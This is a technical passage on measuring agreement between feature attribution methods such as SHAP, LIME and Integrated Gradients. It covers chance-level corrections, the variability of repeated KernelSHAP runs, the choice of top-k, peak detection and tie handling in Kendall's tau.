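Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German Credit, with 20 features, than on COMPAS, with seven. They suggest that two methods are less likely to produce consistent explanations when there are more features, because more rankings and signs are possible. They add that the lower agreement on news sentences is consistent with this explanation.

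Their main example is that rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower on German Credit than on COMPAS when they compared the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the features. Using the same percentage on both datasets keeps the chance level of feature agreement equal, since k/d is the same, but the chance level of rank agreement is still 0.14 on COMPAS and 0.05 on German Credit. Suppose two methods agree on the positions of 30% of the features and match on the rest only by chance. Their rank agreement would be about 0.40 on COMPAS and 0.34 on German Credit, even though the underlying agreement is the same.

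Correcting for chance would remove only part of the problem. Suppose the positions two methods give a feature typically differ by at most a tenth of the list's length. That is less than one position in a list of seven features, so most features match exactly, but it is two positions in a list of 20, so most do not. Rank agreement would be much lower for the longer list even though the differences are the same relative to its length, while Kendall's tau would be about the same for both.

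Rho and tau are better suited to testing the claim because their chance level is 0 for any number of features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used rho to compare the explanations of different models that make the same predictions. More than 60% of model pairs had a rho below 0.50 on a text dataset with 856 features, compared with fewer than 20% on a dataset of banknote measurements with four features.

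Part of that gap could still come from the length of the lists. Two random rankings of four features reach a rho of at least 0.50 in 5 out of 24 cases, whereas two random rankings of 856 features practically never do. This effect is too small to explain the whole gap. But the paper attributes the gap to feature interactions, which tree-based models can use and linear models cannot, and not to the number of features. Because the two datasets differ in both respects, comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

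More features may well cause more disagreement, if only because a longer list has smaller gaps between neighbouring scores. A cleaner test would vary the number of features while keeping the model and predictions the same. It would add up the scores within groups of related features and measure how agreement changes as the groups get larger.

### Running SHAP twice on the same prediction

Random rankings are an easy standard to beat. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a harder one, the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. KernelSHAP simulates a missing feature by filling in values from a sample of training rows, called the background. A new sample can change the attribution scores even when the model, input and prediction stay the same.

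The effect can be large. In their version of German Credit, the model gave one applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan as the top three features, while another ranked savings, the current account and credit history highest. Over five runs, the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

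This applicant is an extreme case. The team explained the test predictions of five kinds of model on four datasets to find out how common such changes are. They ran SHAP five times per prediction, usually with 100 background rows, a common sample size in SHAP's tutorials. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per prediction. The table shows the results for FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data, with randomly chosen background rows.

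| Dataset | Features | Test predictions | Pairs of runs over the Euclidean threshold | Pairs over the top-three Jaccard threshold | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 0% | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

The Euclidean distance between two runs almost never exceeded its threshold, while the Jaccard distance (one minus Jaccard similarity) between their top three features often exceeded its own. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, because Euclidean distance alone doesn't reveal the changes in the top features.

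Checking whether the leading feature changes is useful because it needs no threshold. On German Credit and Diabetes it rarely changed, so most of the changes in the top three must involve positions below the first. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious payment arrears, the leading feature changed in 43% of the pairs, and it differed across the five runs for 68% of the borrowers. A borrower who asked for the main reason behind a prediction could easily get a different answer from another run.

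Rankings generally differed more between runs when the predicted probability was near 0.5, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, some models had larger rank changes for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Uniformly low attribution scores might explain this, since features with similarly small scores easily swap ranks.

A larger background sample reduces disagreement. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the share of pairs over the Jaccard threshold on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training rows brought it down to zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs stayed over the threshold for the two neural networks even with all the training rows, except with one way of choosing the background. With 16 features, there are 65,536 combinations of present and absent features, and KernelSHAP evaluated only 1,024 of them, so the choice of combinations also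 added noise. More computation can therefore remove much of the disagreement, but even with 100 background rows, one run over the Give Me Some Credit test set took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

The team also tested a medical dataset with 278 features, limiting each explanation to ten nonzero scores. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of the pairs, well above the rates on the smaller datasets. This fits the idea that more features mean more disagreement, but Hwang and colleagues point out that the dataset and the settings also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of features.

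### Two thresholds from two random models

Both thresholds come from simulated explanations. For Euclidean distance, Hwang and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. A group of $g$ leading features, about a third of all $d$ features, gets an average share $s$ of the total $T$, and the others divide the rest. If $\kappa$ controls how closely the shares stay to their averages, two simulated explanations $X$ and $Y$ have an expected squared distance of

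$$\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\|^2 = \frac{2T^2}{\kappa + 1}\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{g} - \frac{(1-s)^2}{d-g}\right)$$

The team set $T$ to 0.4, tried several values of $s$ and $\kappa$, and used the square root of the smallest result as the threshold. With ten features, the threshold is 0.125.

For ranked lists, the threshold comes from a Mallows model, which starts from one true ranking and produces noisy copies. The probability of a copy is proportional to $q^D$, where $D$ is the number of pairs of features that the copy puts in the opposite order to the true ranking. With $q = 0$ every copy matches the true ranking, and as $q$ approaches 1 the copies become completely random. The simulation drew 20,000 pairs of copies for each $q$ of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the threshold is the lowest of the three average distances. For the top three features on German Credit, it is 0.298.

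The Jaccard threshold can be stricter than the Euclidean one. If two sets of three features differ at all, their Jaccard distance is at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.298 is therefore equivalent to a threshold of zero, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, and the percentages in the table are the shares of pairs with different top-three sets. A tiny change in score can change the top-three set if the third and fourth features are nearly tied. Exceeding the Euclidean threshold of 0.125 requires a score of about 0.09 to move from one feature to another, which is 22% of the assumed total of 0.4.

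The Mallows model itself often exceeds the Jaccard threshold. In a list much longer than k, the probability that two noisy copies have the same top-k set is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1-q^i}{1+q^i}$$

For k = 3 and q = 0.3, this is 0.43, so 57% of the simulated pairs have different top-three sets. All four percentages in the table are lower, so FT-Transformer's explanations were more stable than the mildest version of the random model, even though 24% to 49% of the pairs exceeded the threshold derived from it. This version of the random model ranks a different feature first in 46% of pairs, which is close to the 43% on Give Me Some Credit but about ten times the rate on German Credit.

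Hwang and colleagues also compared the full rankings for each German Credit applicant with simulated sets of five rankings. For the median applicant, 68% of the simulated sets disagreed at least as much as the real rankings, compared with only 0.2% for the applicant with the contradictory explanations.

The Dirichlet model produces more disagreement at the top of the list than the Mallows model does. With ten features, its three leading features have the same average share, so which comes first is random, and at least two-thirds of simulated pairs have different leading features. The fixed total of 0.4 also makes the threshold too high for some predictions. If two explanations each have absolute scores that add up to only 0.08, and each puts its whole total on a different feature, they contradict each other completely but are just 0.11 apart, which is below the threshold. Such low totals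 may be common on Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers had serious arrears and many predictions probably lie close to the average.

The contrast between 0% and 49% is therefore partly a product of the thresholds. A fairer comparison would simulate lists of scores from a single random model, calculate both distances for the same simulated pairs, and set each threshold so that the same share of pairs exceeds it. The raw changes don't depend on the thresholds. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in half of the pairs, and the top feature changed in more than 40%. A user who reads only the top of the list would notice both changes.

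Hwang and colleagues describe their random models as yardsticks and say that exceeding one of their thresholds establishes neither statistical significance nor practical harm. They chose the simulation settings partly to match the variation in real explanations, which makes the simulations realistic but also means that real explanations cannot be expected to differ much from them.

### Changing the number of top features

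The team repeated the analysis on German Credit for other values of k, recalculating the threshold each time. The table gives the share of pairs whose top-k sets differ, averaged over four ways of choosing the background, alongside the share for the Mallows model with q = 0.3.

| k | SHAP runs on German Credit | Mallows model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 55% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 57% |
| 4 | 35.8% | 58% |
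| 5 | 45.7% | 58% |

One of the four ways, K-Means, hardly varies between runs and lowers the averages in the middle column. Even so, the two columns have different shapes. In the Mallows model, neighbouring features swap places about as easily at the top of the list as further down, but in real explanations the leading features usually have larger gaps between them, so the top is steadier than the rest. The model therefore exaggerates the noise among the first features, and any conclusion about stability relative to the model depends on k.

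Give Me Some Credit is an exception to this pattern. With random background rows, 52.6% of the pairs had different top-two sets, slightly more than the 49% that had different top-three sets. When the second and third features are nearly tied and the fourth is well behind, a swap between second and third changes the top-two set but not the top-three set.

### Reruns as a baseline for comparing methods

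Suppose the top three features from one run of SHAP and one run of LIME differ for half of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, and those from two runs of SHAP differ just as often. This result gives no reason to think that LIME differs from SHAP more than SHAP differs from itself. A study comparing the two methods needs each method's disagreement with itself as a baseline, because both rely on random samples.

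The reruns also show which part of the scale is usable. At least one of the top three features changed in 49% of the pairs, so the average feature agreement between two runs of SHAP is at most 0.84, while the chance level for three of ten features is 0.30. A second method with a feature agreement of 0.80 would be almost as close to one run of SHAP as another run of SHAP is. Read on a scale from 0 to 1, the same score would suggest that the two methods really disagreed on a fifth of the top features.

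For correlations, statisticians have a formula for this effect. If method A has an average correlation of $r_{AA}$ between its own runs and method B one of $r_{BB}$, and their errors are independent, the correlation between single runs of A and B is on average no higher than

$$r_{AB} \le \sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$$

If SHAP's runs correlate at 0.81 and the other method always gives the same result, the limit on the correlation between the two methods is 0.90. This is higher than SHAP's correlation with itself because only one of the two lists contains noise. A method's agreement with itself is therefore a baseline, not a strict upper limit on its agreement with others. The formula also fails when two methods make similar errors. For example, two SHAP variants that use the same background rows can agree with each other more than either agrees with its own rerun on new rows.

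The easiest solution is to reduce the noise until it no longer matters. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to do this, so their comparisons between methods need the rerun baseline much less. An ordinary user with 100 background rows cannot assume the noise is that small. Averaging several runs before comparing methods would help, and the spread between the runs would show how much noise was left.

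What counts as a rerun depends on what the user holds fixed. Hwang and colleagues also retrained each model from different random seeds and explained the same inputs with the same explainer settings. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did, while on the two larger datasets the new sample had the greater effect. For a bank that explains the decisions of one fixed model, only the new samples matter. If the bank retrains the model every month on a small dataset, some of the differences between this month's SHAP explanation and last month's LIME explanation will come from the model, so the baseline must also include retraining.

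## How many top features to count

For the loan application, A and B have a feature agreement of 0.50 on their top two features and 1 on their top three. The table shows which feature enters each top-k set as k grows.

| k | Enters A's set | Enters B's set | Features shared | Feature agreement | Corrected for chance | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 income | f1 income | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
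| 2 | f2 existing debt | f3 years in job | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | f3 years in job | f2 existing debt | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | f4 account age | f4 account age | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | f5 savings | f8 dependants | 4 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 6 | f6 length of loan | f7 years at address | 4 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | f7 years at address | f6 length of loan | 6 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0.29 |
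| 8 | f8 dependants | f5 savings | 8 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.25 |

Each step down the lists adds zero, one or two shared features. The step to k = 2 adds none, because A's second feature is debt and B's is years in the job. At k = 3 each set gains the feature that the other already had, so the count rises by two. At k = 4 both sets gain account age, which adds one. The next two steps add none, and the last two add two shared features each.

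The drop at k = 2 reflects a real difference, since debt scores 0.10 more than years in the job in A and 0.10 less in B. The drop at k = 5 and 6 comes from features whose scores are all 0.04 or less. Feature agreement does not distinguish between these drops. The second also pushes the corrected value below zero, because two random sets of six would share 4.5 of the eight features on average, and A and B share four.

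Rank agreement behaves differently because a feature that the two rankings place in different positions never counts as a match, however large k is. Debt and years in the job count as shared from k = 3 onwards, but their positions differ. Only income and account age match exactly, so after k = 4 the score falls as the same two matches are divided by a larger k.

The choice of k can change which of two explanations is closer to A. Explanation C is the copy of A with the number of dependants moved to first place, and its feature agreement with A rises steadily from 0 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 8. B is closer to A at k = 1, 3 and 4, C is closer at k = 6 (0.83 against B's 0.67), and they tie at the other values.

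### Overlap rises while exact matches fall

Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k grew, for all their models on COMPAS and generally on German Credit too. They explain that larger top-k sets are less likely to contain shared features with the same rank. This cannot be literally true, because the number of exact matches never falls as k grows. The proportion of positions that match falls instead.

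Rank agreement at k is the average match rate over positions 1 to k. It would stay flat if every position matched equally often, as it does for unrelated rankings, where the average is 1/d at every k. A falling curve therefore means that methods match less often further down the list than at the top, which is a finding about the explanations and does not follow from the definition. The curve also gives the match rate at each position. If $R_k$ is the average rank agreement at k, position k matches in a share

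$$k R_k - (k-1)R_{k-1}$$

of the predictions. A rank agreement of 0.60 at k = 2 and 0.50 at k = 3, for example, means that the third position matches only 30% of the time.

Krishna and colleagues mention feature agreement as an exception, because it must reach 1 once k covers every feature. On the news sentences, they compared k = 3, 7 and 11. Gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP, and the difference was clearer at larger k. Chance agreement cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for every pair of methods at a given k. But the difference must shrink to zero as k approaches the sentence length, so a study that counted nearly all the words would not find it.

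Both trends appear in Aswani and Shetty's *Explainable News Summarization* (2024). They used two language models, BART and PEGASUS, to summarise 500 articles each, from the BBC (the XSum dataset) and from CNN and the Daily Mail. They scored the words with four methods (attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP) and added up the scores within each sentence, so the features were whole sentences. They then varied k from 2 to 11.

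Agreement can appear to improve or worsen as k grows, depending on the measure. Feature agreement rose with k for every pair of methods. It was highest between attention and DeepLIFT, at 0.75 on the BBC articles and 0.60 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles when k = 11. Rank agreement fell as k grew. It was around 0.2 at k = 2 on the BBC articles, and only 0.07 between attention and DeepLIFT at k = 10 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

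Aswani and Shetty attribute the lower scores on CNN and Daily Mail articles to their length and complexity, but length alone may explain the difference. These articles average about 760 words, compared with 431 for the BBC articles. At 22 words per sentence, that is roughly 35 sentences compared with 20, so the chance level at k = 11 is about 0.31 for the longer articles and 0.55 for the shorter ones. After correcting for chance, both peak scores are a little over 0.4, and the difference between the datasets nearly disappears.

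The same problem affects their remedy for disagreement. They split each article into segments of related sentences, had the model summarise each segment, and compared the explanations segment by segment, with k no higher than 4. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP at k = 4 doubled from 0.33 to 0.67. But four sentences are a much larger part of a segment than of an article, so more agreement is expected by chance. If a 35-sentence article were split into five segments of seven, the chance level would rise from 0.11 to 0.57, and agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.24 before the split and 0.23 after it.

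That calculation depends on the assumed size of the segments, but measures that don't use a cut-off support the same conclusion. On the BBC articles, the average Spearman's rho between attention and DeepLIFT fell from 0.64 for whole articles to 0.43 for segments, and their pairwise rank agreement from 0.75 to 0.68. Aswani and Shetty conclude that segments help methods agree on the important sentences but not on their order. However, shorter lists alone would produce much the same pattern.

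### Agreement@k

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) experimented with the choice of k in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They used the same task, type of model and six methods as in their 2024 study of words and phrases. The dataset, e-SNLI, also records which words people marked as justifying each answer.

Their measure, agreement@k, is the general form of the score in the 2024 study and can compare any number of methods at once. The relevance $r(w)$ of a word is the share of methods that include it in their top k, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all the words that at least one method includes:

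$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{|\{w : r(w) > 0\}|}$$

The score leaves out words that no method selects, so agreement that a word is unimportant does not raise it. Two methods cannot score below 0.5. If they select k words each and share none, all 2k words have a relevance of 0.5, which adds up to k, and dividing by 2k gives 0.5. If no two of six methods select the same word, the score is 1/6, so scores for different numbers of methods are not comparable.

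For two methods, the formula reduces to $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, even if they select different numbers of words. A and B share one of their top two features, so their agreement@2 is 0.67, while their feature agreement is 0.50. Agreement@2 between two methods is never below 0.5, so small differences matter more than they seem to. A rise from 0.55 to 0.65 corresponds to a rise in feature agreement from 0.18 to 0.46.

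Agreement rose with k for most pairs of methods. The exception was LIME and Partition SHAP, whose high agreement was most noticeable at small k. Chance accounts for part of the rise in the other pairs. In an input of 21 words, the average length in e-SNLI, two random selections score about 0.52 at k = 1 and 0.66 at k = 10.

Their groups of similar methods also differ from those that Krishna and colleagues found on text.

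| | Krishna and colleagues | Kamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | news sentences | pairs of sentences |
| Model | LSTM | DistilBERT |
| Top-k words | largest absolute scores | highest scores |
| SHAP variant | KernelSHAP | Partition SHAP |
| Highest agreement | among gradient-based methods | LIME with Partition SHAP |
| Lowest agreement | pairs with LIME or KernelSHAP | pairs with gradient times input or plain Integrated Gradients |

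The experiments differ in so many ways that k cannot be the only cause. The rule for picking the top words probably matters. A word that counts strongly against the predicted class can rank first under the first rule but never enters the top k under the second. "Plain" Integrated Gradients also differs slightly from the method of Sundararajan and colleagues because it omits the multiplication by the input. Kamp and colleagues tested the multiplied version separately, and it agreed somewhat better with other methods. But its agreement with gradient times input was still in the lowest group, although the corresponding pair had agreed strongly on COMPAS and German Credit.

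### Five ways to choose k

Most studies count a fixed number of top features, k, usually between 1 and 10. Sometimes the study's purpose determines k. Bastings and colleagues (2022), whom Kamp and colleagues cite, used k = 1 and 2 because they were looking for specific shortcut cues. Jesus and colleagues (2021) used six features in a study of fraud analysis. In other papers the choice is harder to justify. *CID* (2025), which derives importance from the changes that would reverse a prediction, compares its scores with those of SHAP, LIME and another method at k = 4 on datasets about diabetes and heart disease. The agreement expected by chance at k = 4 is 0.50 with eight features and 0.20 with 20, so the same k can make high agreement easier to reach on one dataset than on another.

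A small k also makes the scores coarse. *MCIR* (2026) reports the Jaccard similarity of the top four features and two rank correlations, averaged over ten runs on simulated data. It compares its importance scores with those of LOCO, which measures how much a model's predictions worsen without a feature, and with those of a region-weighted version of LOCO.

| Compared with *MCIR* | Kendall's tau-b | Spearman's rho | Jaccard similarity at k = 4 |
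|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.436 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Region-weighted LOCO | 0.449 | 0.594 | 0.667 |

The two versions are about equally close to MCIR when measured by correlation, while the second seems closer when measured by Jaccard similarity. But two sets of four features can have only five Jaccard similarities: 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.60 and 1. About three additional shared features in total over ten runs would be enough to produce the difference.

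Some studies fix k and report only whether the sets differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared the top three SHAP features of different models that had made the same prediction. At least one feature differed in 76.8% of the comparisons, made up of 8.0% where all three differed and 68.8% where one or two did. The average feature agreement could therefore be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.69. The share of comparisons that show a difference can also depend on k, because a longer list has more places for a difference. Two top-ten lists with nine features in common count as different, even though their feature agreement is 0.90. Hwang and colleagues varied k in their SHAP reruns to check for this effect.

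k can also be set as a share of the input's length. Krishna and colleagues took a quarter of the average sentence length, which gave 11, and used that value for every sentence. Pruthi and colleagues (2022) set k to 10% of each input's length, which keeps the chance level at about 0.10 for every input. This assumes that a text twice as long has twice as many important words, but the model's prediction for a long review can depend on a single sentence.

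With a score threshold, the number of top features depends on the explanation. Camburu and colleagues (2019) counted a word as important if its score was above 0.1. Applied to absolute values, this rule selects income, debt and years in the job in both A and B. But if B's method reported every score at twice the size, account age would also pass, at 0.18, even though the explanation would otherwise be the same. Scores also tend to be smaller in longer texts. If they add up to 1, the average is 0.10 in a ten-word sentence and 0.02 in a 50-word one, so the same threshold can select several words in the first and none in the second.

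Where people have marked the important words, k can be the average number they marked. In e-SNLI that average is four, with a standard deviation of three, so four is too many for some inputs and too few for others. Such annotations are expensive, and most datasets have none. Kamp and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that needs only the attribution scores and gives each method its own k for each input.

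### Counting peaks

Their rule treats the scores as a line running through the sentence and selects its peaks. A word with score $a_i$ counts as a peak if

$$a_i > a_{i-1}, \qquad a_i > a_{i+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i > \bar a$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score in the input. In the following invented example, a method explains why a model classified a restaurant review as negative. The average score is 0.113.

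| Word | Score | Higher than both neighbours | Above average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| staff | 0.05 | yes | no | no |
| were | 0.03 | no | no | no |
| friendly | 0.20 | yes | yes | yes |
| but | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| the | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| food | 0.12 | yes | yes | yes |
| was | 0.04 | no | no | no |
| terribly | 0.30 | no | yes | no |
| cold | 0.35 | yes | yes | yes |
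| (full stop) | 0.01 | no | no | no |

The rule selects "friendly", "food" and "cold", so k is 3. A fixed k of 3 would have selected "cold", "terribly" and "friendly". The rule skips "terribly", which has the second-highest score, because a word next to it scores higher. Kamp and colleagues regard neighbouring high scores as parts of one signal.

The rule can also create disagreement. If a second method swaps the scores of "terribly" and "cold", its peaks are "friendly", "food" and "terribly". The two methods then share two of three words, whereas they would share all three with a fixed k of 3. The rule works only for inputs with a natural order, because reordering the columns of a table can change the number of peaks. In the loan table's current order, A's absolute scores fall steadily from left to right, so income is the only peak, assuming a feature at the edge has to exceed just one neighbour.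 Alternating the four leading features with the four in the tail gives three peaks for the same explanation.

On e-SNLI, peak detection mainly helped gradient times input and plain Integrated Gradients, the methods with the lowest agreement. The table shows their gains in agreement@k over several fixed values of k. There was no gain over fixed values above 5. The last row is an estimate of how much random selections would gain from the same change in size, assuming a 24-word input and the average peak counts that the team later published.

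| Gain over a fixed k of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random selections (estimate) | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The original table's caption calls these scores "summed", while the text calls them means. If they were sums over the five other methods, the largest gain would be only 0.02 per pair. They are more likely to be means, because the team's later paper reports gains of 0.00 to 0.02 for individual pairs at k = 4.

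Even so, only gradient times input gained more than random selections would, and only when compared with a k of 1, 2 or 3. Neither method did when compared with k = 4, the average number that people marked.

Kamp and colleagues also note that the numbers of peaks, from 4.5 for Partition SHAP to 7.3 for plain Integrated Gradients, are close to human preferences. But the number of peaks alone is not enough to distinguish signal from noise, because random scores have peaks too. In a list of independent random scores, a word ranks higher than both neighbours a third of the time, and higher than both neighbours and the median in 7 out of 24 cases. For 24 words that makes about six peaks, not far from the number for the two weakest methods.

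According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, the perturbation-based methods and the plain gradient lose their advantage with peak detection, but the scores the team published a year later for the same rule do not support this. LIME and Partition SHAP reached an agreement of 0.78 with each other, while plain Integrated Gradients never exceeded 0.59 with any method.

### Phrases instead of words

In the later paper, Kamp and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by the kinds of words that methods select. About 10% of the top four words from gradient times input and both versions of Integrated Gradients were punctuation marks. The methods also differed on noun phrases such as "a man". In 1,963 two-word phrases of this kind that the other leading methods had also highlighted, the plain gradient selected the noun 99% of the time. In about half of those cases, gradient times input selected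 the article instead.

Counting phrases instead of words removes such differences. A parser divided the average input of 24.4 words into 15.3 phrases, and a phrase counted as selected if it contained at least one selected word. Counting phrases is reasonable for a task where "a man" and "man" carry the same information, but Kamp and colleagues warn that the difference between a word and its modifier can matter elsewhere. In a film review, highlighting "hardly" would suggest a different reading of "hardly funny" than highlighting "funny" would.

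Peak detection seemed to do better with phrases than with words, raising agreement by up to 0.07 over a fixed k of 4. The largest gain was between gradient times input and plain Integrated Gradients. But these two methods touched 3.6 and 3.7 phrases per input with the fixed k, and 6.5 and 6.9 with peak detection. Random selections of those sizes from 15.3 phrases would score about 0.57 for the fixed k and 0.64 for peak detection, the same gain of 0.07. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that agreement gets easier as methods select more, so they looked for a stricter threshold.

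The original threshold is too low when many scores are negative. The scores 0.30, −0.25 and 0.05 have an average of 0.03, so even 0.05 passes. Averaging only the positive scores raises the threshold to 0.175, and only 0.30 passes. With this change, all six methods selected between 3.3 and 4.6 words on average, close to the four that people marked.

| Threshold | Words selected by plain Integrated Gradients | Its agreement with other methods | Agreement with its own shuffled scores |
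|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 7.3 | 0.58 to 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Average of positive scores | 3.5 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.55 |

The new threshold lowers plain Integrated Gradients' agreement scores with other methods, but it lowers the baseline more, so the scores are slightly better evidence that the methods agree at all. The evidence is still weak because the lowest new score only equals the baseline.

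### A curve or a single number

Since any single k can mislead, a study could report agreement at every k, as Aswani and Shetty did from 2 to 11. For A and B, plotting agreement against k shows that the explanations differ in second place, share their top four features and disagree about lower-ranked features, which a single score of 0.67 or 1 would not show. The plot should also show the chance level, k/d, because otherwise the rise towards 1 at the end looks like improving agreement.

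The cost is the amount of material. Six methods make 15 pairs, and ten values of k turn them into 150 numbers for each measure and dataset. Readers then have to pick out the ones that matter, or rely on the authors' choice. Rank-biased overlap avoids this by averaging feature agreement over all depths, but its persistence parameter $p$ is also a choice of depth. It has a chance level as well. For two unrelated rankings of the same $d$ features, the extrapolated version averages

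$$\frac{1 - p^d}{d(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to A and B.

| p | Features an imaginary reader looks at, on average | Rank-biased overlap of A and B | Chance level | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

A more patient reader finds more agreement between A and B before correction, but less after it. The values still vary much less than feature agreement does, because the average smooths out the dips at k = 2 and k = 6. This stability is useful for ranking many pairs of methods, but it hides where in the list the explanations differ.

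The full curve of agreement at each $k$ is more useful to publish than a single score, because readers can calculate rank-biased overlap for any $p$ from the curve but cannot recover the curve from one rank-biased overlap score. The calculation also works on curves averaged over many predictions, as long as the lists have the same length. If there is room for only one number, the most defensible $k$ is the number of features that the explanation tool displays, chosen before anyone has seen the results. For a bank that shows its loan officers three reasons for each decision, agreement at $k = 3$ is more useful than agreement at $k = 6$.

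## Zeros, ties and tiny scores in sparse and dense attributions

Explanations A and B are dense attributions. All eight features have nonzero scores, and no two scores in the same explanation have the same size, so every feature has its own rank. A sparse attribution gives most features a score of exactly zero, which leaves those features tied. Calculating a rank correlation or picking a top-k set then requires a rule for handling ties. Software often applies a default rule without the user noticing, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the explanations themselves do.

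### Where the zeros come from

When the user limits the number of features, LIME first selects the features and then fits a linear model using only those, so a selected feature can get credit for the effect of a similar one that was left out. A zero from LIME means that the feature was not selected, though it may still affect the prediction.

Attention weights can also be sparse. Most models use softmax to turn a raw score for each word into weights that add up to 1, and softmax never returns exactly zero. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) studies an alternative called sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every raw score and replaces negative results with zero. For raw scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, softmax gives weights of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, while sparsemax gives 0.70, 0.30 and 0.

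Researchers still build sparsity into models to make them easier to explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes training methods that penalise nonzero attention weights, and reports that sparser attention leaves fewer components to trace when working out how one internal feature influences another. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) found systematic disagreement among five explanation methods applied to the same students and models. She then proposed models that are interpretable by design, including InterpretCC, which uses adaptive sparsity to keep its explanations short.

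A zero can also mean that a feature is redundant. The score in *MCIR* measures how much information a feature adds beyond what closely related features provide, and in theory it is exactly zero if the feature adds nothing. If a dataset contains the same income column twice, and each copy counts as related to the other, both score zero. A Shapley calculation would normally split the credit between them.

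### Noise in the tail

Dense attributions have few ties, but the order of their smallest scores may be mostly noise. Suppose each score in A has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Savings and the length of the loan have absolute scores of 0.04 and 0.03, so a single run would reverse them about 24% of the time. It would almost never reverse income and debt, whose scores are 0.10 apart.

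*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods for scoring the columns of relational databases, which consist of several linked tables. The scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset instead of one prediction. Two of the methods estimate the same Shapley values, one by averaging over random orders of the columns and the other with KernelSHAP's weighted regression. These two often agreed perfectly on the top columns, but on several tasks their rankings diverged further down.

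Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that both estimates had converged, and they attribute the remaining differences to the two estimation procedures. But both procedures estimate the same values, so any difference must be an error in at least one of them. The stopping rule for the random orders required a stable ranking only among the most influential columns, and most methods gave the vast majority of columns very low scores, so noise in those low scores is a likely cause of the differences.

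### Tau-a and tau-b

Suppose both loan explanations keep their scores for income, debt and years in the job, but the other five features are set to zero. Of the 28 pairs of features, 17 are concordant, one is discordant (debt and years in the job), and the ten pairs of zeros are tied in both explanations.

Kendall's tau has two common versions that treat such pairs differently. With $C$ and $D$ again counting the concordant and discordant pairs, let $P$ be the number of all pairs, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ the numbers of pairs tied in each explanation. Then

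$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{P} \qquad\qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_A)(P - T_B)}}$$

Tau-a divides by all 28 pairs, including the ties, so it is 16/28. Tau-b leaves the tied pairs out of the denominator, which gives 16/18. A third option is to order the tied features arbitrarily and calculate tau as if there were no ties.

| Treatment of the five zeros | Tau |
|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.57 |
| Tau-b | 0.89 |
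| Ties in column order in both explanations | 0.93 |
| Ties in opposite orders | 0.21 |
| No zeros (the dense originals) | 0.50 |

Tau-a equals the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties, because a randomly ordered pair is as likely to be concordant as discordant. Tau-b measures agreement only on the pairs that the explanations order. Both are defensible, but they measure different things, so researchers should state which one they used.

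Breaking ties by column order is harder to defend. A program that sorts features by score may leave tied features in the order of the data table. If it does so for both explanations, all ten pairs of zeros count as agreement. In long lists, this can hide complete disagreement. For example, if two explanations from Hwang and colleagues' 278-feature medical dataset had ten nonzero features each and none in common, column order would give them an average tau of about 0.86, while their tau-b would be −0.04.

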